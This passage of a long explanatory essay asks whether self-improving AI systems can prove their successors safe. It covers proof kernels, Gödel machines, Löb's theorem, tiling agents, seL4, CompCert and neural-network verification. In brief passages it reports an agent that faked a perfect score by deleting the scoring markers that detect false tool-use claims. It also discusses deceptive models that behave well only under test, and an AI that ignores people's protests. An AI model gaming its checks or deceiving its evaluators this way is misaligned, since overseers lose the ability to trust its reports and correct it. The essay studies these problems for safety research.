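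The commenter also suggested a more general method, requiring a safety proof with every proposed change. He acknowledged that this rules out changes that are safe but not provably safe, but didn't think the restriction was severe. The other participant agreed that undecidability in general doesn't prevent useful special cases, but said it had never been his worry. He doubted that such methods could cover a distant descendant built on principles nobody yet understands without restricting its design too much.

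Pérez-Acle reaches a similar position from the other side. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can admit or refuse any other program. Someone building an AI might need the gatekeeper to admit only one good successor at a time.

### What refusal costs

A verifier that refuses whatever it can't judge will turn away some safe and useful designs. How much is lost depends on the specification.

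If a filter can enforce a prohibition, the loss may be only in how people have to write the program. Any program that never sends the boiler a forbidden setting can be put behind a filter that passes permitted settings and blocks the rest. The filter never has to block anything, so the boiler receives the same settings as before, and the combination is easy to prove safe. Pérez-Acle's program q does nothing, so it can be replaced by a program that stops at once, which is trivial to verify. The filter works only if it can recognise a forbidden action when the program attempts it, which is realistic for a temperature setting but not for "never cause a death".

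With duties, a sound verifier excludes some behaviour that obeys the rule. Suppose a verifier is sound for the rule "answer every question eventually, with a number", and accepts infinitely many programs. A program can list the accepted ones, so you can write a program d that takes question number k, runs the kth listed program on that question, and adds one to its answer. Every program on the list answers every question, so d does too. But d and the kth program give different answers to question k, so no accepted program does exactly what d does. You could avoid this loss by changing the rule to "answer within a second, with 'don't know' if necessary". A filter with a clock could enforce that, although some questions would then get worse answers.

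For a self-improving AI, the losses from refusing good changes can add up over many rounds. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that judges each proposed change. The chances of accepting a dangerous change must have a finite sum over all rounds, and the chances of accepting a good one must have an infinite sum. A sound verifier meets the first condition because its chance of accepting a dangerous change is always zero, but it can fail the second by refusing too many good changes. A verifier that keeps accepting one good change in a hundred forever still meets the second condition. If the chance of accepting a good change starts at a half and halves with each round, the sum never exceeds 1, and improvement will probably stop after a change or two.

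Which of these is closer to the truth for a real AI depends on whether proofs get harder to find as the designs get better. The undecidability theorems don't settle this, because they prove only that the verifier must refuse some safe programs, which may or may not include the best ones.

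## Can an AI safely approve a successor more complex than itself?

An AI can safely approve a far more complex successor, and a proof written before anyone switches the AI on can cover every later version. The creators need a small proof checker and one belief about their formal system T that T can't prove. A difficulty arises if the successor will act on its own proofs, because the AI then needs that belief too. This limit is on logical strength, so it would be the same for a successor half the AI's size.

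### A small checker for a growing system

A small fixed program, called a proof-checking kernel, can enforce the rule that every change must come with a valid proof of its safety. Suppose an AI consists of a kernel and a core, which does everything else and can propose a new core at any time. The kernel does the following:

1. read the proposed core q and the text offered as its proof;
2. check that the text is a valid proof in T of the statement "while q is in control, it meets S, leaves the kernel intact and hands over control only through the kernel";
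3. if the proof passes, install q, and otherwise keep the old core.

The creators prove the statement in step 2 for the first core before they switch the AI on. If the statement is true of one version, the next version must come through the kernel, with a proof in T. If T is sound, the statement is also true of the next version. By induction, it's true of every later version, so it's an invariant.

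Suppose the AI controls a boiler and starts at one megabyte, or 8 million bits. It stores weather records and household habits, and it doubles in size with each change. After 20 changes it fills about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The kernel, including the axioms and rules of T, might stay at 50 kilobytes throughout. The creators' theorem, that no version ever sends the boiler a forbidden setting, also stays the same length.

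The core proposes a faster way to check settings. The new core tests whether each number is a whole number from 0 to 80 instead of looking it up in a list. A short proof shows that both methods accept the same numbers, so the kernel installs the new core. Later, a much larger core arrives with no check, on the grounds that its predictions have never led to a forbidden setting. The kernel keeps the old core because this record doesn't prove that the new one is safe, even though it might be.

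The kernel must read what it approves. At a gigabyte a second, reading a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, and a long proof takes longer. But the kernel never has to compare the number of bits in q with the number in T.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The hardware must behave as the proof describes, with no corrupted memory and no unlisted route to the boiler or the kernel. S must describe what people want. And T must be sound, at least for statements about whether a core is safe.

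For a prohibition, the third assumption is quite weak. If q could break the rule, some finite run of q with particular sensor readings would end in a forbidden setting. Robinson arithmetic can prove the result of any finite run, so if T had also proved q safe, T would be inconsistent. The creators therefore need only one axiom beyond T, "T is consistent". T can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the creators' system must be slightly stronger than the kernel's, but it's hardly any larger.

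Step 2 covers only the time while q is in control. If the kernel required a proof that q and all its successors meet S, T would have to prove that everything the kernel later accepts is safe. The design avoids this by leaving the induction to the creators, but this means the AI can never replace its kernel.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a more ambitious design, in which the machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it proves that the rewrite is useful.

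The initial software has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm, which deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's state;
- the rewards and costs of events and actions;
- what the designers know about the environment;
- the machine's initial state, including all its software;
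- arithmetic and probability;
- the utility function u, which might be the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

Including the software in its own axioms isn't circular, since a program can be written to print its own code. The machine then works as follows:

1. The search produces a candidate program for rewriting the machine, called switchprog, and builds a proof about it. Only six instructions can change the proof, and none of them can add an invalid step.
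2. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a target theorem, which states that running switchprog at a certain time t₁ gives a higher u than carrying on without it.
3. If it does, and there is still time, the machine waits until t₁ and hands control to switchprog, which may rewrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware.

An AI that keeps its current code could still find a better rewrite later. A target theorem therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another one, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

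The search tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each one a share of the time that depends on its length. If the programming language has 16 instructions, a program of 25 instructions gets a share of 1 in 16^25, or about 1 in 10^30. The search is optimal only in the sense that it's slower than the best such program by a constant factor, which is about 10^30 if that program has 25 instructions. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find rewrites that reduce these delays.

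The target theorem does not limit the size of the new software. The machine ignores improvements it can't prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it will never prove any.

His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs them to be sound. Consistency was enough for the boiler's prohibition, but not for comparing expected utilities. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, for instance, we can add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction. Similarly, a machine with a consistent but false axiom about its environment might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

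Rewrites that affect later rewrites cause more trouble. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later changes that the rewrite affects. That is true, but the machine still has to find such a proof. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the little time it takes. But the point of a faster search is to find later rewrites sooner, which helps only if they are real improvements. The machine will adopt those rewrites because it can prove from its axioms that they are improvements. To approve the faster search, it therefore seems to need a proof that whatever it can prove from its axioms is true.

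### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 why such a proof is hard to get. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P.

Write □P for "T proves P", and read the arrow in P → Q as "implies". The derivation uses three facts about any T with enough arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic:

- if T proves P, then T also proves □P, because checking a proof is a finite computation;
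- T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q, because two proofs can be joined into one;
- T proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact carried out inside T.

It also uses a sentence C that refers to itself, built with the same trick that lets a program refer to its own code. C is equivalent to "if T proves C, then P", and T can prove this equivalence.

Now suppose T proves □P → P. Then:

1. T proves C → (□C → P), which is half of the equivalence.
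2. By the first two facts, T proves □C → (□□C → □P).
3. By the third fact, T proves □C → □□C.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3, T proves □C → □P.
5. By our assumption about P, T proves □C → P.
6. Step 5 is equivalent to C, so T proves C.
7. By the first fact, T proves □C, and with step 5 it proves P.

The theory T can prove "if T proves that this successor is safe, then it is safe" only if T can already prove that the successor is safe. The same holds for any statement P in place of "this successor is safe". If T could prove "if T proves P, then P" for every P, it could do so for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is "0 = 1".

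An AI faces the same obstacle with a successor of any size, because the derivation doesn't use the length of P or the complexity of the successor.

### Agents that build agents like themselves

If an AI could work out in advance everything its successor will do, the successor would be no smarter than its parent, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The parent of a smarter successor therefore has to reason in general terms about decisions it can't predict. Soares and Fallenstein think existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war would be a very different problem. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the natural argument that the successor's reasoning is sound because it is much like the parent's, which is sound.

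Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied the problem with simple logical agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the short reference entry *Tiling Agents*, trusting a later agent means being able to prove that it will reach only true conclusions.

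Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b leads to G. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule, and reasons as follows:

1. the child will take an action only if T proves that the action leads to G;
2. whatever T proves is true;
3. so whatever the child does will lead to G.

The parent can't prove step 2 in T. It could instead prove separately that each possible action leads to G, but then it would be doing the child's reasoning itself.

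One way around this is to give the child a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a child that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a child that also uses T₀.

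Each child in this chain has a weaker logic than its parent, but it may be faster and know much more. To allow for a billion generations, the creators could start at T_1,000,000,000. This adds very little information, because a short program can generate the axioms from T₀ and the number a billion, which takes 30 bits to write. Anyone who accepts Peano arithmetic as sound should accept the extra levels too, since each one adds only true statements. The chain is a workable but inelegant answer for any number of changes fixed in advance, but it fails for an AI meant to keep improving without limit.

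Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways for logical agents to avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. They also extended their methods to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows and, very crudely, to probabilistic ones.

New evidence can overturn probabilities, which is a major difficulty with using them. A valid proof stays valid whatever you learn later, so one part of an AI can suggest actions and another can check the proofs. If the checker relies on probabilities instead, the part that suggests actions might get a bad one approved by presenting only the evidence in its favour. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also had no good rule for how agents with limited time should choose actions. These agents can't always find the best action, and a rule that accepts any action above some standard is too weak.

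In a discussion of their work, one commenter proposed that a parent only has to prove that its child will act only on proofs in T and build only children with the same restrictions. The parent can prove both in T from the child's code, without having to prove that T is sound. This is essentially the kernel's invariant. It establishes that all descendants obey the rule, but not that obeying the rule leads to G. Creators who believe T is sound can add that last step themselves, but a parent that acts only on its own proofs about G can't, so it still won't approve the child. The commenter noted another drawback, that no descendant could ever adopt a stronger logic.

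That restriction may be acceptable to creators who want a safety guarantee. The guarantee can hold without the AI proving it. Another commenter, writing about later work on tiling, also preferred to keep one level of the system fixed, provided the rest could become very powerful.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This doesn't guarantee self-trust, since Soares and Fallenstein had already reported that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues therefore looked for positive results and showed that, under certain conditions, an agent has no reason to change itself.

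Their agents use updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Its policy is a table that gives an action for each possible observation.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses the whole table at once. For any table that includes a self-modification, another table produces the same outward behaviour without it, because it contains the resulting actions from the start. If the agent's success depends only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks, both tables are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper treats this result as unsatisfactory, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a decision it can't predict.

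In an older version of the theory, the agent chooses each entry in the table separately, which can leave it stuck with a bad policy. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second try and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects that it pressed red the first time, it will press red again. An agent with this problem has a good reason to modify itself, so the theorem for this version assumes the problem never arises. Demski and colleagues object to their own theorem because the agent then trusts itself on the basis of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They replace it with several narrower assumptions, including one that each self-modification changes only one entry.

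These arguments are mathematical sketches. Even if the details hold up, an agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself might be indifferent and do it anyway. Changing one entry in a table is also much simpler than approving a terabyte of new code.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, drops the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The agent instead learns from experience how good its actions are. Errors in its estimates add up over the steps of the proof but are not magnified. The main theorem states that the average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero over time. The theorem still requires a kind of independence between the agent's choices in different situations. According to the manuscript, this condition can be avoided by accepting a more limited kind of optimality or by requiring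 the agent to explore its environment.

A vanishing average may not be enough for safety. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous change in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The share of disastrous rounds tends to zero, but there are more than 31,000 of them in a billion rounds. Exploration carries a similar risk because a single bad action may be impossible to undo.

### The 10-kilogram agent and its 12-kilogram successor

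The critic of the online proposal thought that a 10 kg agent with enough learned facts to approve a 12 kg successor was already the stronger of the two, and that the real upgrade had happened when it learned those facts. He compared the swap to estimating an unknown number. If you know the number to within a tenth and new data narrow it to a twentieth, you are in the same position as someone who knew it to within a twentieth all along.

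The critic has a point about axioms. If the agent relies on its 10 kg of facts in proofs, they are already part of what it reasons from. But proving something about a program doesn't require the ability to do what the program does. You can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves by reading the code that generates them, even if you would lose every game to it. Similarly, the agent doesn't need to match the faster learning that the proposer expected from the 12 kg agent to prove something about it.

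A different weakness in the proposal is that facts about the world may not give the agent the logical strength it needs. Another commenter explained this with the halting probability Ω. You can raise your lower bound on Ω by running programs and seeing some of them stop, but to get an upper bound you have to know that certain programs never stop, and watching them run can't establish that. The proposer answered that you have good reason to believe a program won't stop if it has run for a very long time and seems stuck in a growing loop. This is reasonable evidence, but an agent that turns such beliefs into axioms may eventually add a false one.

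By contrast, the axiom "T is consistent" contains almost no algorithmic information. If safety means never doing certain things, an agent that adds this axiom to T can approve a successor that takes only actions proven safe in T, however much algorithmic information the successor contains. Turing studied the repeated addition of such axioms in the 1930s, and the proposer mentioned his work as a possible route to stronger agents. This part of the proposal is more promising than the part based on measuring algorithmic information.

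### A billion changes

Like Wilson, Yudkowsky wants proofs because uncertainty compounds with each self-modification, and he has a billion successive changes in mind. If each of n changes has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If a billion changes each carry a one-in-a-billion risk, the total risk is 63%. To reduce it to 1%, the risk per change must be about one in 100 billion.

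Proofs from the same axioms don't fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that T's axioms are wrong in some way that matters, the risk from that source is 1% whether the AI makes one change or a billion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that proof suits changes made inside a computer chip, where everything is close to deterministic, but they don't claim that it gives absolute safety.

Some readers thought the same benefit might be available without proofs. One pointed out that the risk could fall with each change. If it is 1% for the first change, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on, the total stays below 2% forever. Someone else replied that there was no obvious reason for independent risks to shrink that fast.

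Another reader suggested a rule borrowed from probability theory. The AI has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means it has failed for good, and it may make only changes that don't lower the expected score. If it starts at 0.99, its expected score can never fall below 0.99. Since no score is higher than 1, the chance that it has failed can never exceed 1%, however many changes it makes. The argument is correct, but somebody still has to find a suitable score and show that each change follows the rule. Critics in the discussion thought the proposal mostly restated the problem.

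### Testing changes instead of proving them

Most practical work on self-improving programs uses tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the proofs. It improves an agent that writes software. The language model inside the agent stays the same, while the code around it, such as its tools and working methods, can change. The system does the following:

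1. pick an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants;
2. have that agent propose and make a change to its own code;
3. test the new agent on programming tasks;
4. if it still works, add it to the archive.

Weaker agents stay in the archive too, because one of them may lead to a better design later. Over the experiment, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

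In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had warned against relying on statistical tests for changes that could affect how a system represents or interprets its goals.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine, also from 2025, came from a group that included Schmidhuber. The group found that an agent's own test score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This helps with choosing which agent to develop further, but the descendants have to exist before anyone can test them.

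The Statistical Gödel Machine (2025) addresses compounding errors by accepting a change only if tests show an improvement at a chosen confidence level, and by dividing a fixed error budget among the changes. In experiments with image classifiers, it confirmed a real improvement on one dataset and rejected a spurious one on another.

Staying within an error budget can take few tests, even over many changes. Suppose the total budget is 1%, and change number k gets 1% divided by k(k + 1), so that the shares never add up to more than 1%. The first change gets 0.5% and the billionth gets about 1 in 10^20. Suppose also that each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and we want to be confident that the successor's true average is no more than 0.05 below its observed average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, then requires about 1,060 tests for the first change and about 9,200 for the billionth.

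Testing can limit errors about a successor's average performance, but it does little to rule out rare disasters. A successor that fails catastrophically once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of passing 9,200 tests without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a successor's failure rate is below one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the tasks the successor will face later, and the successor would have to behave the same whether or not it was being tested.

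A self-improving system can combine the two methods. The kernel can require a proof that a new core never sends the boiler a forbidden setting, then use tests to choose, from the cores that have such a proof, the one that keeps the house most comfortable. A misleading test may leave the house cold, but the boiler still gets only permitted settings.

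## Does the problem depend on how the AI is built?

How hard it is to prove a program safe depends heavily on how people build it, and much less on how many bits it holds. Programmers have proved a compiler correct for every program it can translate, but a proof about a neural network of 300 neurons can take hours of computing and establish very little.

The five-step argument depends only on the number of bits a system holds. One reply is that if information content alone blocked a proof, it would do so for every kind of system. A logic-based reasoner, a neural network, a brain emulation and a company can all hold more than 10 million bits, so verifiers with 10 million bits could prove none of them safe. The argument would then not be an objection to any particular research programme, such as the attempt to build Friendly AI on formal logic. The proposer of the 10 kg and 12 kg agents expressed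 a similar view about reasoning in general, writing that people are subject to "the same laws of entropy as anything else".

If the reply is right, changing the AI's design does not avoid the problem. The problem may even be worse for a brain emulation than for a logical reasoner. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so an accurate emulation would probably contain more algorithmic information than the verifiers' 10 million bits before it had modified itself.

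However, designs differ in how much information they start with and how much they keep. A program of 5 million bits that stores nothing it reads would stay below the verifiers' limit. If the argument were sound, it would favour small systems that retain little information.

The reply also suggests that the argument's reasoning would rule out things people can already do. Suppose a bank vault opens only when two guards turn separate keys at opposite ends of a room. The guards' brains hold far more information than the design of the lock. But anyone who understands the lock can prove that neither guard can open the vault alone, provided the lock works as designed and each guard has only one key. The proof holds whatever the guards plan or remember, just as the proof for the boiler filter holds for every possible core.

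### Do stable goals depend on the design?

People who say that safety depends on architecture are often thinking about the AI's goals. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* attacks scenarios in which an AI causes a disaster even though its programmers meant it to be friendly. In one scenario, which gave his conference paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* its title, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip while they beg it to stop.

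Loosemore considered this design incoherent. The AI knows that its planning can go wrong, and it can tell from everything else it knows about happiness that this plan is a mistake, yet it acts as though the plan must be right. He expected such an AI to notice the problem and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer.

The essay started a long argument on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that the AI might fully understand the protests and still have no reason to act on them. If its goal refers to brain chemistry, what people say they want is irrelevant to it. Another objected that this is true only if the AI keeps its goal separate from what it learns. If the two are connected, learning more about happiness can also change what the AI tries to do.

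The first commenter answered that some process has to decide how the goals change, and that this process is the AI's real, fixed goal. The other pointed out that a program that crashes is also following its code, but nobody would say crashing was its goal.

The second commenter has the stronger argument, at least about proof. Every program follows its code, but to prove that a goal survives self-modification, you need a statement of the goal and a rule for what may change it. The Gödel machine has both, in its utility function and its target theorem, while an emulated brain has neither. In a scenario from another discussion on the forum, an emulated researcher makes billions of small changes to himself, using only careful human reasoning to judge which are safe. He might well end up with different values, or decide that the risk is too great and stop.

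Connecting goals to knowledge doesn't make the goals stable either. A third commenter under Loosemore's essay warned that if an AI's goals were flexible, no one could tell what they would be after many rewrites. Loosemore predicts that an AI of this design would become safer, but he would need an invariant to prove it.

He did suggest that guiding the AI with thousands of weak constraints could keep it stable. No single constraint has to be satisfied, but together they push the AI towards plans that fit what it knows. He argued that a terrible plan could get through only if a great many constraints failed independently at the same time.

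Having constraints vote on plans is much safer if their errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 constraints vote on each plan, and each has a 10% chance of approving a terrible one. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority approves it is below 1 in 10^200. But if the AI learned all the constraints from the same data, and there is a 1% chance that the data gave them all the same error, the risk is at least 1%. One critic also argued that people disagree about ethics, so constraints that reflect their views will always conflict.

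The forum dispute was about motivation, but a proof for Loosemore's design would have to deal with the same problem. The verifiers would need to establish how the constraints' errors are related. They couldn't do this by counting the bits in the constraints, because the relationship depends on how people build and train the system.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best evidence about what makes large programs provable comes from ordinary software. An operating system's kernel controls the computer's memory and decides which programs run, so an error there can undermine everything else. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, does only what its specification allows. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

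The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

They also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. For example, it runs mostly with interrupts switched off, so the proof doesn't have to cover a possible interruption after every instruction. This structural choice would simplify the proof even if the program stayed the same length.

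For later changes to the kernel, the amount of code affected was a weak predictor of the effort needed to update the proof. One new feature, a faster way for programs to answer each other's requests, affected less than 5% of the code. But it broke assumptions that other parts of the kernel relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Features that had little to do with the rest of the kernel took much less effort to add.

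CompCert, a compiler, translates C into instructions that a processor can run. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, reported that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, a language for writing programs together with proofs. About 14% of those lines described how the compiler works and 76% were proof, which is between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler. The theorem has this form:

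for every C program p, if CompCert compiles p without reporting an error, the result behaves as p allows

If p contains a table of a billion random bits, the theorem still holds for p, because the proof covers each kind of instruction and each way of combining them. The compiled program then holds far more algorithmic information than the compiler, the proof and the axioms put together. (The theorem doesn't say that p itself is safe. A faithful translation of a dangerous program is just as dangerous.)

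CompCert also contains a routine that nobody proved correct. It proposes which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, and a small verified checker accepts or rejects each proposal. The checker's proof would not need to change if the routine were replaced with one a thousand times larger.

The verification made a practical difference. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used randomly generated C programs to test compilers for wrong translations, and reported more than 300 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translation caused by CompCert's verified middle stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages.

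Size does affect how much work a proof takes. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues examined about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects. They measured how much formal text each statement depends on, including its definitions, and found that proof length grows roughly with the square of that amount, so doubling the text makes the proof about four times as long.

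If the same pattern held far beyond these projects, a statement 1,000 times as large would need a proof a million times as long. That would be a serious practical obstacle, but proofs would lengthen gradually, with no sudden limit at the number of bits in the axioms. The measure of size also excludes anything the statement doesn't depend on. In the boiler example, it includes the definition of the filter but not the contents of the core.

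### When machines write the proofs

If an AI can write proofs, 20 person-years of human effort may no longer be needed. A proof checker can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author, so the author can be a logician or a neural network that nobody understands.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which checks Rust programs) and 27% in Lean (which often needs more of the proof written out). On an older set of Dafny problems, where the model only had to prove existing code correct, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

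The large differences between languages are further evidence that success depends on more than size, although the problems were not all the same across languages. Most of the programs were also much smaller than seL4, and the models were given the specifications. Letting a model write the specification too is riskier, as the blank template in Moon and Varshney's test showed.

This suggests a way to use an opaque AI without proving anything about it. An AI with a terabyte of learned weights might design a few-page controller for the boiler and supply a proof that the controller meets S. People can check the controller and ignore the weights. The method works for tasks that a reasonably short and orderly program can do, but not for tasks that need everything in the weights, as an open-ended conversation may.

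### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network's code may be only a few lines long, but most of what the network does depends on its weights. Many networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum z of their inputs and output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

To prove something about every input in a given range, a verifier first works out how large and how small each z can get. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, which both lie between 0 and 0.5:

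- if z = 2x − y + 1, then z lies between 0.5 and 2, so the unit is always on and the verifier can treat it as simple arithmetic;
- if z = 2x − y − 0.5, then z lies between −1 and 0.5, so the verifier may have to consider both cases.

With k undecided units, there are up to 2^k combinations. For 300 units that is about 10^90, though a good verifier can usually rule out most of them together.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, applied this kind of reasoning to an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, which used 45 networks with 300 of these units each. Among other things, they proved for most of the networks that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise that the way is clear. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

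Each network has about 13,000 weights, which at 32 bits each take up about 420,000 bits, less than the text of seL4's C code. But the kernel's proof covers everything its C code does, while the networks' proofs cover a few properties. The kernel's programmers divided it into functions with stated purposes, and the proof can follow those divisions. Training a network doesn't produce such divisions, or at least doesn't label them.

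Verifiers have improved a lot since then. The tool α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025. Since 2022 the contest problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A typical property to verify is that small changes to one particular picture won't change the label the network gives it. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and the properties people want from them are much broader.

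Even a perfect verifier needs an exact specification of what to prove. You can define "every pixel changes by at most 1%" exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of "a picture of a pedestrian". A proof that the label stays the same when a picture changes slightly therefore doesn't show that the label was right to begin with.

The training method also affects how easily a network can be verified. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have many zero weights and fewer undecided units, which made them easier to verify without requiring them to be smaller. The additional zero weights alone made some previously impractical proofs feasible. Reducing the number of undecided units then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

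Understanding how a network works can also shorten proofs about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small networks trained to find the largest of a few numbers. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models. Testing every possible input would prove how accurate such a network is, but Gross and colleagues wrote shorter proofs by working out how the networks found the answer. Proofs based on a better understanding gave guarantees closer to the networks' actual accuracy.

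The remaining difficulty was unexplained noise in the weights. Each piece of noise was small, but the proofs had to allow for the worst case every time, and those allowances added up. Incompressible information does get in the way here, because a short proof has to leave it out and so gives a weaker guarantee. But a small network can still be checked on every input, so a strong guarantee remains provable, though the noise makes the proof longer.

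### Estimating the risk from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe when a proof is out of reach. One of its researchers, speaking for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan as follows:

1. watch the model during training and record structure as it appears in the weights;
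2. use that structure to improve an estimator that works from the weights;
3. combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure;
4. train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, this means its estimates must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A deceptive model could exploit that assumption by behaving well in every test.

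The researcher illustrates this with prime factors. Give each whole number from 1 to 2^30 a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. The usual estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04, based on the assumption that the other numbers follow the same pattern. A mechanistic estimator might start from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results give no information about the other numbers, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

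That estimate depends on an unproven assumption, and the researcher warns that such estimators can perform terribly. ARC hopes that whenever one fails, there is a structural reason that someone can find and add to the calculation.

One of ARC's best results so far is for networks of a standard type with random weights. For random inputs, ARC's method estimates a network's average output more efficiently than testing does, on average over such networks. Random weights hold the most algorithmic information for their size, so a large amount of information doesn't prevent a good estimate. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure that the method doesn't account for.

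ARC uses Kolmogorov complexity to look for that structure. If only one network in a million has some easily checked property, you can describe a network that has it by its position in a list of such networks, which saves about 20 bits. Networks that behave unusually therefore have lower complexity. But the shortest description may take far too long to run, as it does for AlphaZero. The researcher suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

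Cryptography gives a reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can find out in a reasonable time how the original worked, only what it does. Suppose you scramble the boiler filter this way, using a 256-bit random seed. The scrambled version holds at most about 256 bits more than the filter and the scrambling program together. It behaves the same as the original, but a verifier who has only the scrambled code may never find a proof that it is safe. Someone who kept the original and the seed could prove it fairly easily, if they had also proved that scrambling never changes what a program does. Two verifiers can therefore have very different chances of proving the same program safe, even though the number of bits it holds is the same.

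The plan has large gaps. The researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. It has also spent little time on real-world inputs or on deciding what behaviour to train for. The estimates can also be wrong, particularly if training against them teaches the model to produce a low estimate while remaining dangerous. But if ARC's method worked, it could estimate the chance of a one-in-100-billion failure without running 300 billion tests.

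### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) kept proof as the ideal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. When certainty isn't possible, the certificate can establish a limit on the probability of harm.

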